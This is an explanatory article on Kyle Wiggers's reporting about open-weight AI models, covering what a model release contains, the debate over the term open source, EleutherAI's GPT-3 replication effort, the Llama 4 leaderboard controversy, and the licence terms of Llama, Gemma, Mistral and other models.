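# Kyle Wiggers's coverage of open-weight models and the meaning of open-source AI

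## Who Kyle Wiggers is and what an AI model release contains

Kyle Wiggers is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the news site VentureBeat and then, from March 2022 to June 2025, for TechCrunch, a site about start-ups and the technology industry. During those years a growing number of companies published AI models for anyone to download, and many called them open source. The term comes from software, where it has a fairly exact meaning, and software advocates objected that many of the models did not fit it. Critics accused some companies of openwashing, or presenting something as open when important parts of it are closed or restricted.

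Companies have described two kinds of model as open source, and much of the quarrel concerns the difference between them. An open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation, all under terms that allow nearly any use.

Most public information about Wiggers's career comes from Chris Roush, who reports job changes in business journalism on Talking Biz News. Wiggers was a senior staff writer covering AI at VentureBeat when *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch* (Roush, 2022) reported that he would start his new job on 28 March. He joined TechCrunch as a senior reporter and became its AI editor three years later, according to *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025). He held that post for about three months. On 6 June 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving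 TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) reported that he would leave the following week for a communications job. Roush did not name the employer, so it is unclear whether Wiggers went to work for a developer whose models he had covered.

His articles are news reports and interviews written around the time of a release, not research or advocacy. They are good evidence of what a company announced, what it called its model and how its staff answered a reporter's questions, but much weaker evidence of anything that takes longer to find out, such as whether outsiders can reproduce a model's test scores.

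TechCrunch blocks automated research tools, so this account relies on citations and other people's descriptions of Wiggers's articles there. *Allen Institute for AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the Seattle research nonprofit usually called Ai2, cites his 1 February 2024 report, titled "AI2 open sources text-generating AI models -- and the data used to train them". The citation gives the article's date and subject but not what Wiggers wrote under the headline, and editors often write headlines themselves. Still, the headline lists the data separately from the models, and a reader new to the field may wonder why that was necessary.

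### The parts of a release

A language model is a very long calculation. Text goes in as a list of numbers, and the calculation gives a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. The weights determine those probabilities. They start out random. A training program then takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

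w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L(w) for the error on the current batch, ∇L(w) for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this step over an enormous quantity of text. When it stops, the developer has a file of numbers, which is what people download when they download a model.

Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines without the developer's involvement, and the developer cannot take it back. They can also adapt it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the same training procedure briefly on their own text, such as a law firm's contracts. The model's size limits both in practice. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight model as of July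 2026, with 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, it would need 5.6 terabytes, far beyond the hardware a private person is likely to own.

The weights need a program to carry out the calculation in the right order, and the program needs a table for turning text into numbers and back. The code for running the model is usually short, and few people argue about it.

The training code is a different program that produced the weights. An outsider can read it to learn which settings the developer chose and in what order the stages of training ran, and can reuse it to train another model. The training data is the text the model learned from. Researchers who have it can search it for somebody's medical records, or for questions from a well-known test, which would inflate the model's score on that test. Otherwise, they have to guess what the data contains from how the model behaves.

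Training data consists of several collections because developers train models in stages. They begin with a huge, general body of text (pretraining), then use smaller, more carefully chosen material to teach the model to follow instructions or reason at length (post-training). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from the later stages. A developer who published only the pretraining text would therefore withhold the material behind a growing share of what the model can do.

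Documentation covers what an outsider could not learn from the files, or could learn only slowly, such as how the developer filtered the data, which tests it ran, and what the model does badly. The last part of a release is the licence, which sets out who may do what with the other parts. A developer can put the code under one licence and the weights under another, so a headline about an "open" model may be true of only one of them.

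Ai2's Olmo 3 shows how much a model release can contain. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, in versions for general chat, step-by-step reasoning and experiments with reinforcement learning (training by reward). They also published the data, separate code for pretraining and post-training, training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. They describe the release as covering "every stage, checkpoint, data point, and dependency used to build it". Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when a model gained an ability, or to return to an early stage and train the model differently from there.

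Few developers publish this much. The software developer Simon Willison, who is not involved in the project, singled out the Olmo series on his weblog because most open-weight models come without their training data, training process or checkpoints. Ai2 makes a similar distinction in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), where it says that open weights let people use and adapt a model, while its fully open releases add the data and code that people need to understand one. This is a sound distinction, because nobody can tell which websites a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on by inspecting its weights. Ai2 also has an interest in drawing the distinction, since full releases set it apart from larger rivals.

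Rebuilding a model is the most demanding thing an outsider could want to do, and even a full release makes it possible only in principle. Someone still has to pay for the computing, and small differences in hardware and in the order of the calculations mean a second run will normally produce a similar model with different weights.

### Four freedoms and the Open Source Definition

Software advocates typically assess what a release permits by asking whether anyone who receives the program is free to use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The idea goes back to Richard Stallman, the programmer who started the Free Software Foundation in 1985.

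The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a separate nonprofit, turned similar ideas into a checklist for licences, the Open Source Definition, and approves licences against it. Two of its ten points matter most for AI. Point 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, so a licence that is free for everyone except large companies fails. Point 6 forbids restrictions on using the program in any field of endeavour, including business, so a licence that allows every use except military work also fails.

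OSI set out its reasons in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which objects to the terms under which Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama 2 model. Its main argument is that nobody can know in advance what software will be useful for. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets, which OSI attributes to the lack of restrictions on its use. OSI sees problems even with a clause that only tells users to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

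This argument is strong on benefits that nobody foresaw, but weaker on harms that people do foresee. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer with that worry may well want a licence that forbids such use, but point 6 does not allow one. The developer may lose little by this, because a restriction reliably stops only careful people, who read the terms and have lawyers. A licence is unlikely to stop someone set on building a weapon, and the criminal law applies to that person whatever the licence contains.

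Three imagined releases of the same model show how the licence and the published parts each affect the four freedoms. The first developer publishes the weights under a licence that excludes large organisations and bans medical use. The second publishes the same weights under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that requires little more than passing on the licence text and marking changes. The third publishes everything, including the data and the checkpoints, on similarly permissive terms.

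| Freedom | Weights, restrictive licence | Weights, Apache 2.0 | Everything, permissive terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Smaller organisations only, and never in medicine | Anyone, for any purpose | Anyone, for any purpose |
| Study | The weights and the model's behaviour | The weights and the model's behaviour | Also the data, training code and checkpoints |
| Modify | Fine-tuning, within the licence's limits | Fine-tuning without such limits | Fine-tuning, or changing the data or code and training again |
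| Share | Only with the restrictions attached | Yes, with the licence and notices | Yes, for every part |

Suppose a small hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes. The restrictive licence forbids this use. Under Apache 2.0, the hospital can install the model on its own servers, fine-tune it on old notes and give the result to a nearby clinic. Then a pharmacist notices that the summaries keep getting the dose of one drug wrong. The hospital can fine-tune the model on corrected examples and test whether the error goes away, but it can't find out where the error came from or whether other drugs have the same problem. If the developer has published everything, the hospital's engineers can search the training data for the drug's name. They might find an outdated leaflet copied across hundreds of web pages, and could then look for other leaflets from the same source.

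The change from the restrictive licence to Apache 2.0 expanded only what the hospital could use and share, while publishing the data and code expanded only what it could study. Points 5 and 6 deal only with permission, so the Apache 2.0 weights easily meet them. Whether those weights count as open source depends on a part of the Definition that caused much less trouble when it applied only to software.

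### What counts as the source of a model

Open-source software has to come with its source code, which point 2 of the Definition describes as the form of the program in which a programmer would prefer to make changes. For ordinary software, that form is rarely in doubt. A programmer writes source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that people mostly can't. Anyone with the source can change a line and compile it again, often within minutes, but it is much harder to change the program from the machine instructions alone.

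Two things could count as the source of a trained model. The first is the training data together with the training code. On this view, the weights resemble compiled instructions because an automatic process produced them and no one can read them, so a company that publishes only the weights has withheld the source. The second is the weights themselves. Developers who want to change a finished model seldom retrain it from the raw text, which would be very expensive for a large model. Instead, they train the existing weights further, as the hospital did. If source means the form people prefer to modify, there is a good case for calling the weights the source.

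Both comparisons are partly right, but each fails in different cases. Weights are nearly as useful as source code to someone who wants to modify a model, but far less useful to someone who wants to study one, as the pharmacist's question showed. The Definition had no need to separate the two purposes, because in software a single set of files serves both.

OSI seems to have noticed the difficulty early. It objected to Llama 2's licence, which it could judge by the old rules, and described what Meta offered as "resources available to some users under some conditions". But it made this argument only on the assumption that the term "open source" could validly apply to a language model, which comprises several resources of different kinds. OSI was by then running a series of events to agree on what "open" means for AI. The resulting Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires the code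 but accepts a detailed description of the training data in place of the complete data.

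## Released weights, from EleutherAI's GPT-3 project to Llama 4's test scores

The question of what should accompany a model's weights arises only once somebody publishes them. When Wiggers wrote for VentureBeat in early 2021 about EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, the public could not download the best-known language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Customers used an API to send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's answer back. OpenAI had licensed the model itself exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company.

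Wiggers did not report OpenAI's reasons for withholding the weights, although the company had published them months earlier. OpenAI (2020) said that API sales would help pay for its research, and that few organisations could afford to run such a large model. It also wanted to be able to cut off customers who misused the model, which it could not do if it released the weights.

### The plan to rebuild GPT-3

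Connor Leahy, EleutherAI's co-founder, told Wiggers that the group started as "something of a joke". Leahy had suggested on a chat server that someone should try to replicate GPT-3, then set up a separate server with Leo Gao and Sid Black to do it. They had free use of Google's AI chips through a research programme, but worked out that training a model of GPT-3's size on them would take more than two years.

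CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, offered its hardware free of charge instead. In return, EleutherAI would publish a model that CoreWeave's customers could use and, as Leahy put it, "thank them very loudly". In its own history of the project, EleutherAI (2021) said the deal also required it to distil the model, which meant training a smaller one to imitate it that would be cheaper to run.

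The full model's weights were to take up 350GB to 700GB, since there would be 175 billion of them at two or four bytes each. Wiggers reported that the model might be ready as soon as August. Leahy also gave an August date to an AI newsletter, according to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*.

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data either, so EleutherAI assembled its own from 22 smaller collections and called it the Pile. Wiggers gave its size as 835GB, which matches neither EleutherAI's figure of 825 GiB nor the decimal equivalent, about 886GB.

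He asked about prejudice in this data but not about who owned it, which later became a serious problem. One of the collections, Books3, contained copyrighted books from a piracy site. In July 2024, Proof News and Wired reported that the Pile also held subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. EleutherAI had by then begun removing some collections, and in June 2025 it released the Common Pile, a dataset limited to works whose licences allow such use. Wiggers covered that release for TechCrunch on 6 June, shortly before he left. Reporters could trace the books and subtitles because EleutherAI had published the data.

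### The argument over releasing it

In the 2021 article, Wiggers objected mainly to biased output. Models learn prejudices from the text they train on, and OpenAI itself had noted that GPT-3 could place "Islam" near words such as "terrorism". He also cited a warning from Middlebury Institute researchers that extremists could use text from such models to radicalise people.

Leahy replied that anyone who wanted extremist propaganda could get it more cheaply from a troll farm, which pays people to post under false names. He thought convincing machine-written text would become cheap whether or not EleutherAI released a model, so withholding one would change little. He thought a release would also let academics study a technology otherwise "locked inside industry labs".

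EleutherAI told Wiggers that it had carried out "extensive bias analysis" and left some datasets out of the Pile because they were too negative about certain groups. But Leahy argued against censoring a model's training data and wanted systems that could learn about evil and use that knowledge to fight it. Wiggers reported both positions without pointing out the tension between them, and he did not name any of the excluded datasets or give any results from the analysis.

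He left other claims unchallenged too. Leahy said EleutherAI had shown that a group of smart people could build such a model, but the group had not yet released one of any size. When Wiggers asked about the environmental cost, Leahy said that training would use much less energy than a medium-sized website or "a single trans-Atlantic flight". The article gives no figure for any of these, and it is unclear whether Leahy meant the energy used by the whole aeroplane or one passenger's share. Wiggers quoted no other interview. Someone from OpenAI could have made the obvious reply to the troll-farm argument, that a company can close a customer's account but cannot recall a model file once people have downloaded it.

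EleutherAI made a fuller case on its blog. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed that the method was simple and that it worked. EleutherAI expected well-funded groups to copy it regardless. It also argued that safety researchers needed the weights, which an API did not provide, to study how the model worked inside. But it said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do.

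That limit matters because much of the argument rested on experience with GPT-3, which people had been using without catastrophe. That experience was a good reason to think a second GPT-3 would be safe enough, but we can learn little from it about a far more capable model. EleutherAI's current work reflects this difference, since the group now develops safeguards for open-weight models that are meant to survive fine-tuning by whoever downloads them.

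In an early case of misuse, in June 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J model on millions of posts from a 4chan message board known for extremism. He then let the model post there without revealing what it was. One person did this without a troll farm, which counts against Leahy's claim about cost. The episode does not show that the posts radicalised anybody. Kilcher also put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but they were later removed.

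### What EleutherAI released

August 2021 came and went without a full-size model, and EleutherAI never released one.

| Model | Weights published | Number of weights | Share of GPT-3's 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Up to 1.5% |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 11.4% |
| Pythia (a set of models) | December 2022 | 19 million to 13 billion | Up to 7.4% |

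VentureBeat also covered GPT-J, reporting that EleutherAI had trained it for five weeks on Google's chips and released it under Apache 2.0. The article repeats passages from Wiggers's earlier piece almost word for word, but unlike that piece, it does not end with his name, so he may not have written it. EleutherAI found that GPT-J performed about as well as a similarly sized version of GPT-3, with 6.7 billion weights.

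The larger model was late mainly because of a worldwide shortage of graphics chips. EleutherAI also cited its volunteers' day jobs and training crashes, which happened more than once because the volunteers forgot to clear old checkpoints off a disk that was too small.

GPT-NeoX-20B came out about six months later than planned, with roughly a ninth of the intended weights. It was still the largest English-language model that anyone could download, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*. They work with EleutherAI, but they acknowledge that their claims for GPT-Neo and GPT-J exclude an existing 11-billion-weight model because it did worse than much smaller ones.

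The delay also bears on the argument about release. EleutherAI had written that if volunteers could build a GPT-3, just about anyone could. Its volunteers could not, at least at full size. Richer organisations could, and by the end of 2022 the largest public model was as big as GPT-3, while GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth largest. I think Leahy was right that well-funded groups could do it but underestimated how hard it would be for everyone else.

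### Independence from commercial backers

In March 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed the institute's funders, including CoreWeave, Hugging Face, the design company Canva and the image-generator developer Stability AI. Wiggers reported the news for TechCrunch on 2 March. Others have quoted him as asking whether "commercially motivated ventures like Stability AI and Hugging Face" might influence the group's research.

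EleutherAI does not seem to have answered him directly. In its announcement, it said that it did not intend to restrict access to its server or hide its research, and that donations and grants would pay for the work. Even if it kept its research open, a funder could affect which questions the researchers chose to study.

The clearest sign of a backer getting something in return dates from February 2022, before the nonprofit existed, when CoreWeave and a partner offered GPT-NeoX-20B through their own online service a week before EleutherAI published the weights. The advantage was small and fitted the deal Wiggers had described a year earlier. EleutherAI also stopped trying to build ever larger models at about the time it took the new funding. This is weak evidence that companies that sell AI influenced it, because it had written in 2021 that building models was only a first step towards studying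 them.

Wiggers's question is still relevant. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that foundations still ask EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, how they can know that she won't "pull an OpenAI". A backer can also be sold. Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer.

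### Llama 4's test scores

By April 2025, large companies were releasing weights themselves and competing over test scores. Meta published two Llama 4 models that month, Scout and Maverick, under its own licence. In its launch statement, which Willison quoted, Meta said an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it second on the site.

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that a voter will prefer one to the other:

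P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead only about 53%. A model can therefore climb several places if its answers are slightly more pleasant to read.

Testers soon noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently from the one on LMArena. Wiggers covered the discrepancy for TechCrunch, but it is unclear from secondhand accounts whether he found it himself or followed up on testers' posts. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company often experimented with several variants and that the LMArena version was optimised for chat.

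LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clear that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". It promised to change its rules and test the public version. The published contests showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth.

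By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd on the list. The ranking embarrassed Meta, but it is a poor measure of Maverick's quality. The Decoder noted that many of the models' scores differed only slightly, and that some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from many tests, placed it 15th of 101 models at its release.

Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this: "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said users were seeing uneven quality because the services running the model needed several days to set it up properly. Test settings can also change a model's score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers worded as "The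 best answer is A". EleutherAI had run into the same problem with GPT-NeoX-20B, when changing how it scored one multiple-choice test affected the result about as much as making a model 26 times larger.

Set-up problems could not explain the LMArena result, though, because Meta had submitted a different model. Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). LMArena let some companies test variants privately and publish only the best score, which inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but they also tested the effect on the site with their own models.

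### What the weights let outsiders check

Outsiders caught the discrepancy because Meta had published Maverick's weights. Testers could choose their own settings and repeat a test, and Meta could not swap the model between runs. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tested how well the models followed long, complicated plots. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens (fragments of text), but at 120,000 tokens it answered only 15.6% of questions correctly. Maverick answered 28.1% correctly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6%.

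Customers can run the same kind of test on a closed model through an API, but they have to trust the company about which model is answering. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on LMArena's public list was the one its developer sold.

Meta did not release the experimental version's weights, so outsiders could read its answers in LMArena's records but could not ask it new questions or find out how Meta had changed it. The public weights were also not enough to establish whether Al-Dahle's denial was true. A model that scores much better on a well-known test than on fresh questions of the same difficulty may have seen the test in training, but there can be other explanations. Researchers could search the Pile for test questions that GPT-J might have memorised, but Meta did not let them search Llama 4's training data.

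## Licence restrictions on Llama, Gemma and Mistral models

Anyone could download Maverick and test it, but Meta's licence limited what else they could do with it. Meta had released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a new licence that allowed commercial use, and announced the model as open source. OSI objected because the licence excluded some users and some uses.

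### Llama's licence by version

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, copy, change and redistribute the model for free, with several exceptions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release must ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse "in its sole discretion". Robison (2023) pointed out on launch day, in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, that Snapchat had 750 million users and that TikTok and WeChat probably also exceeded the limit. An analyst told her the clause seemed designed to stop large competitors from benefiting.

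The clause in effect excluded only a handful of companies, which Meta could have listed by name. It counts users only once, in the calendar month before a version comes out, so a start-up that reached 700 million users a year later would keep its rights to that version. It also exempts a company that receives Llama as part of another company's finished product.

The licence's acceptable use policy affects many more people. Much of it bans things that are already crimes, such as fraud and terrorism, but it also bans lawful work involving military uses, controlled substances and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The policy forbids this, whatever certificates the company holds, though the company could still use Llama for unrelated work such as answering questions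 about bills.

The rule on outputs changed the most. Developers often have a large model write training examples for a smaller one, because this costs much less than paying people to write them. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences banned using Llama's answers to improve any other company's language model. Meta lifted the ban with Llama 3.1, but required any published model trained on Llama's answers to have a name starting with "Llama". Mitchell's marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows the new wording, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) repeats it.

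With Llama 3.2, Meta also began withholding rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. This exclusion covered the whole Llama 4 release, since Scout and Maverick are both multimodal. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the user threshold at 700 million.

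| Version | Training other models on its answers | Developers based in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Banned, except to improve Llama 2 | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Banned, except to improve Llama 3 | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Allowed, if the new model's name starts with "Llama" | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | As for Llama 3.1 | No rights in the multimodal models |
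| Llama 4 (April 2025) | As for Llama 3.1 | No rights in the multimodal models, which means both Scout and Maverick |

Going by Meta's own answers, the EU rule lets an American company build a product on Llama 4 with engineers in its Paris office and sell it in France, but bars a French company from building the same product. The rule also bars those engineers from using the model for their own projects if they are domiciled in the EU.

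### A start-up that trains on another model's answers

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon wants a small model, called Contas, to answer questions about accounting software. It plans to have a large model write 100,000 sample questions and answers, and to train Contas on them.

Llama 3's licence forbids a start-up from using the model's answers to train a model of its own. The start-up could use them to improve Llama 3, but the result would still be a version of Llama 3, covered by Meta's licence.

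The start-up can go ahead with Llama 3.1, but it has to publish the result as "Llama Contas", even though the model contains none of Meta's weights. It doesn't have to display the words "Built with Llama", which Meta requires only for products that contain Llama. The naming rule covers models that a company distributes or makes available, so the start-up could keep the name Contas for a model it used only internally. It is less clear whether a paid online service would count as making the model available. The start-up can't use Llama 4, because Lisbon is in the EU.

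The start-up would have the least trouble with a large model under Apache 2.0, which sets no conditions on a model's output. The start-up could train Contas on that output, call it anything and sell it. It would have to pass on the licence text and notices only if it distributed the large model or a modified version of it.

### The OSI's objection and Meta's replies

In 2023 OSI argued that Llama's licence was not open source because its user threshold and acceptable use policy conflict with the Open Source Definition's rules against discriminating between users or fields of use. OSI did not dispute that Meta could limit what competitors did with Llama, but it objected to Meta calling the result open source. It also argued that open source lets people decide how to use a technology "without the need to engage with another party". In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers and government agencies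 to email the company if the licence prohibits what they want to do, and promises to consider each request. This may well help them, but OSI thinks nobody should have to ask for such permission.

In 2025, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argued that the Llama 3 licences failed the same two rules, and that this was clear without the new Open Source AI Definition. It overstated two details. It accused Meta of excluding "any persons in the European Union from using the model", but the exclusion covers only multimodal models and still lets Europeans use finished products that contain them. It also claimed that every earlier restriction remained, although Meta had relaxed the rule on outputs. The licences are still not open source despite these errors, because a licence fails the Open Source Definition if it excludes even one group. A commenter on the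 Open Source Initiative's forum later posted the Llama 4 clause that excludes EU developers.

Meta has replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists. This is a reasonable point about training data, on which open-source supporters disagree, but it doesn't answer the objection to Llama's licence. As the analyst firm RedMonk argued in *AI* (2024), people who could not yet define open-source AI could still tell that limits on user numbers or revenue would disqualify a model. Llama's licence withholds rights from some users, whatever turns out to count as the model's source.

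Meta also defends the restrictions on safety grounds. In its FAQ answer on whether Llama is open source, Meta describes a "bespoke commercial license" with protections against misuse, but never says yes. Safety could explain the acceptable use policy, but it explains the other terms poorly. Snapchat is no more likely than a small company to misuse a model. Europeans can use products built on Llama 4, so the EU clause does not protect them from the model and more likely protects Meta from European regulators. Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University student whom the Open Source Initiative (OSI) mentors, also suggested regulation as a possible reason in a talk summarised in OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025).

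Even the use policy is hard to enforce. Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or how the model responds, so it mostly has to rely on reports of violations. It can then end the licence and require the user to delete the model.

### How reporters described Llama and Gemma

Some reporters found the problem on the first day by reading the licence. Robison's headline for Fortune called Llama 2 an "open-source breakthrough", but the rest of the headline and most of her article were about the fine print. She also quoted Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, who said Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but was far more open than other leading models of recent years. The trade site The Stack was blunter. Targett's headline there, *Meta's Llama 2 AI is free and not just for research*, went on to say that the model was "not open source".

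Ars Technica first called Llama 2 open source, then changed its wording to "source-available". This was an improvement, since software developers use that term for code that people can read but not use freely. "Open-weight" is more accurate, because "source-available" still suggests that Meta had published the model's source, which is doubtful when the training data was missing.

Independent accounts barely cover how Wiggers described Llama 2, so it would be unfair to class him as either a careful or a careless reporter. His February 2024 headline about Ai2 used "open sources" as a verb, but the release included the training data. That month, RedMonk complained of "a credulous press" that repeated companies' claims, and illustrated its article with a VentureBeat headline about "open source AI", but Wiggers had left VentureBeat almost two years earlier.

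RedMonk's other example was The Verge, which called Google's Gemma models open source although Google had avoided the term. Google had written in February 2024 that it was being "precise about the language" because the Open Source Definition has requirements about redistribution, derived works and discrimination. It added that existing open-source ideas "can't always be directly applied to AI systems", and that it wanted to enable responsible access. RedMonk praised Google for this and disclosed that Google was a customer. It also observed that the more modest label had not hurt Google, since everyone understood that the models were available.

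### Whether the terms put companies off

Google labelled Gemma honestly, but its terms still caused problems for users. The terms banned certain uses and let Google restrict anyone it reasonably believed was violating them, so a company that built a product on Gemma depended to some extent on Google's judgement.

In March 2025 Wiggers wrote in TechCrunch that the licence terms of Gemma and Llama deter commercial users. Independent accounts describe little of his evidence, but developers were reaching a similar view. A month later Willison, in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, wrote that Llama's licence was becoming "much more of a liability" because Llama now had real competition. He thought the licence was just limiting enough to make some people choose another model.

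That is one experienced developer's opinion, and it is hard to test. By July 2025 Willison considered Chinese models the best open-weight models, and Alibaba's Qwen team released all its new models that month under Apache 2.0. Toscano found that Qwen was the most common starting point for other models on Hugging Face, with about 2.5% of all models there built on it. Developers may have chosen Qwen for its licence or simply because they thought it was better.

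In 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, replacing its special terms with a licence that companies' lawyers already knew. The change weakens Google's earlier argument that open-source licences fit AI models awkwardly, because it showed that Google could use one for the weights regardless of what anyone decided about the data.

### Mistral's three kinds of licence

The French company Mistral has used permissive, research-only and custom licences, sometimes for models it released on the same day. In December 2025 it released Devstral Small 2, a coding model with 24 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. It released the larger Devstral 2, with 123 billion weights, under what it called a "modified MIT" licence. Mistral Large 2, from 2024, was free for research and other non-commercial use, but businesses had to buy a licence.

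Devstral 2's modified licence gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in worldwide monthly revenue, even for versions that other people have modified. Unlike Meta, Mistral checks the limit against the preceding month, so a growing company could build a product on Devstral 2 and lose the right to run it after a single month above the limit. The limit also applies to the revenue of a user's employer so, read literally, it stops an engineer at a large bank from trying the model at home.

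The ordinary MIT licence has no such limits, so "modified MIT" is a misleading name for these terms. Moonshot AI used the same name for Kimi K2's licence, but its much smaller change only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Its licence for Kimi K3 goes further and requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement once their annual revenue passes $20 million. Moonshot dropped the "modified MIT" label for K3 and, as Willison noted with approval, calls the model open-weight.

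Mistral's latest large model, Large 4, has a trillion weights. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, described it as a challenge to Chinese dominance of open-weight models but did not name its licence. Given Mistral's licensing record, a company would need to read the terms before building on it.

### Missing licence texts and practical users

A model with a permissive label may come without the licence text and copyright notices that Apache 2.0 and MIT require people to pass on when they redistribute it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They checked the files in the 28,724 chains where all three parts had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label.

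Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications, which were on the code-sharing site GitHub, 74.2% had both. The comparison suggests that AI developers adopted the labels of open-source software without its licensing practices. The model percentages cover only Hugging Face models that had permissive labels and that somebody had built an application on. Many others have no licence label at all. Toscano put the share at nearly 60% in his sample of about 20,000 models tagged as open, though he warned that the tags were unreliable.

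Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text, a user may have no legal permission and could face a lawsuit. That is possible, but a developer who has labelled a model "Apache 2.0" would probably struggle to win a case against someone who relied on the label. The more likely problem is delay when a customer's lawyers ask for documents that nobody kept.

Many people who run these models at home don't worry about the licence restrictions. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own machines. They collected posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and closely analysed 134 of them, along with 2,270 comments. Some members were "purists" about the term open source, and of these, one group wanted everything needed to rebuild a model, including the data, while another wanted to apply the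 established rules for software licences. The "pragmatists" welcomed any release they could use. They cared more about privacy, reliability and the freedom to adapt a model than about whether it met a formal definition.

The study shows what kinds of views people held, but not how common each was across the forum, let alone among companies. The pragmatists' view also makes most sense for hobbyists, who will never have 700 million users and whom Meta is unlikely to pursue. The start-up in Lisbon could be just as practical and still care a lot about the licence, because it determines whether the start-up can sell what it builds.

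### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about a year after Llama 4, and did not release the new model's weights. Willison (2026), in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, reported that people could use the model on Meta's website, but only selected partners could use it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was therefore more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer could use through an API. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

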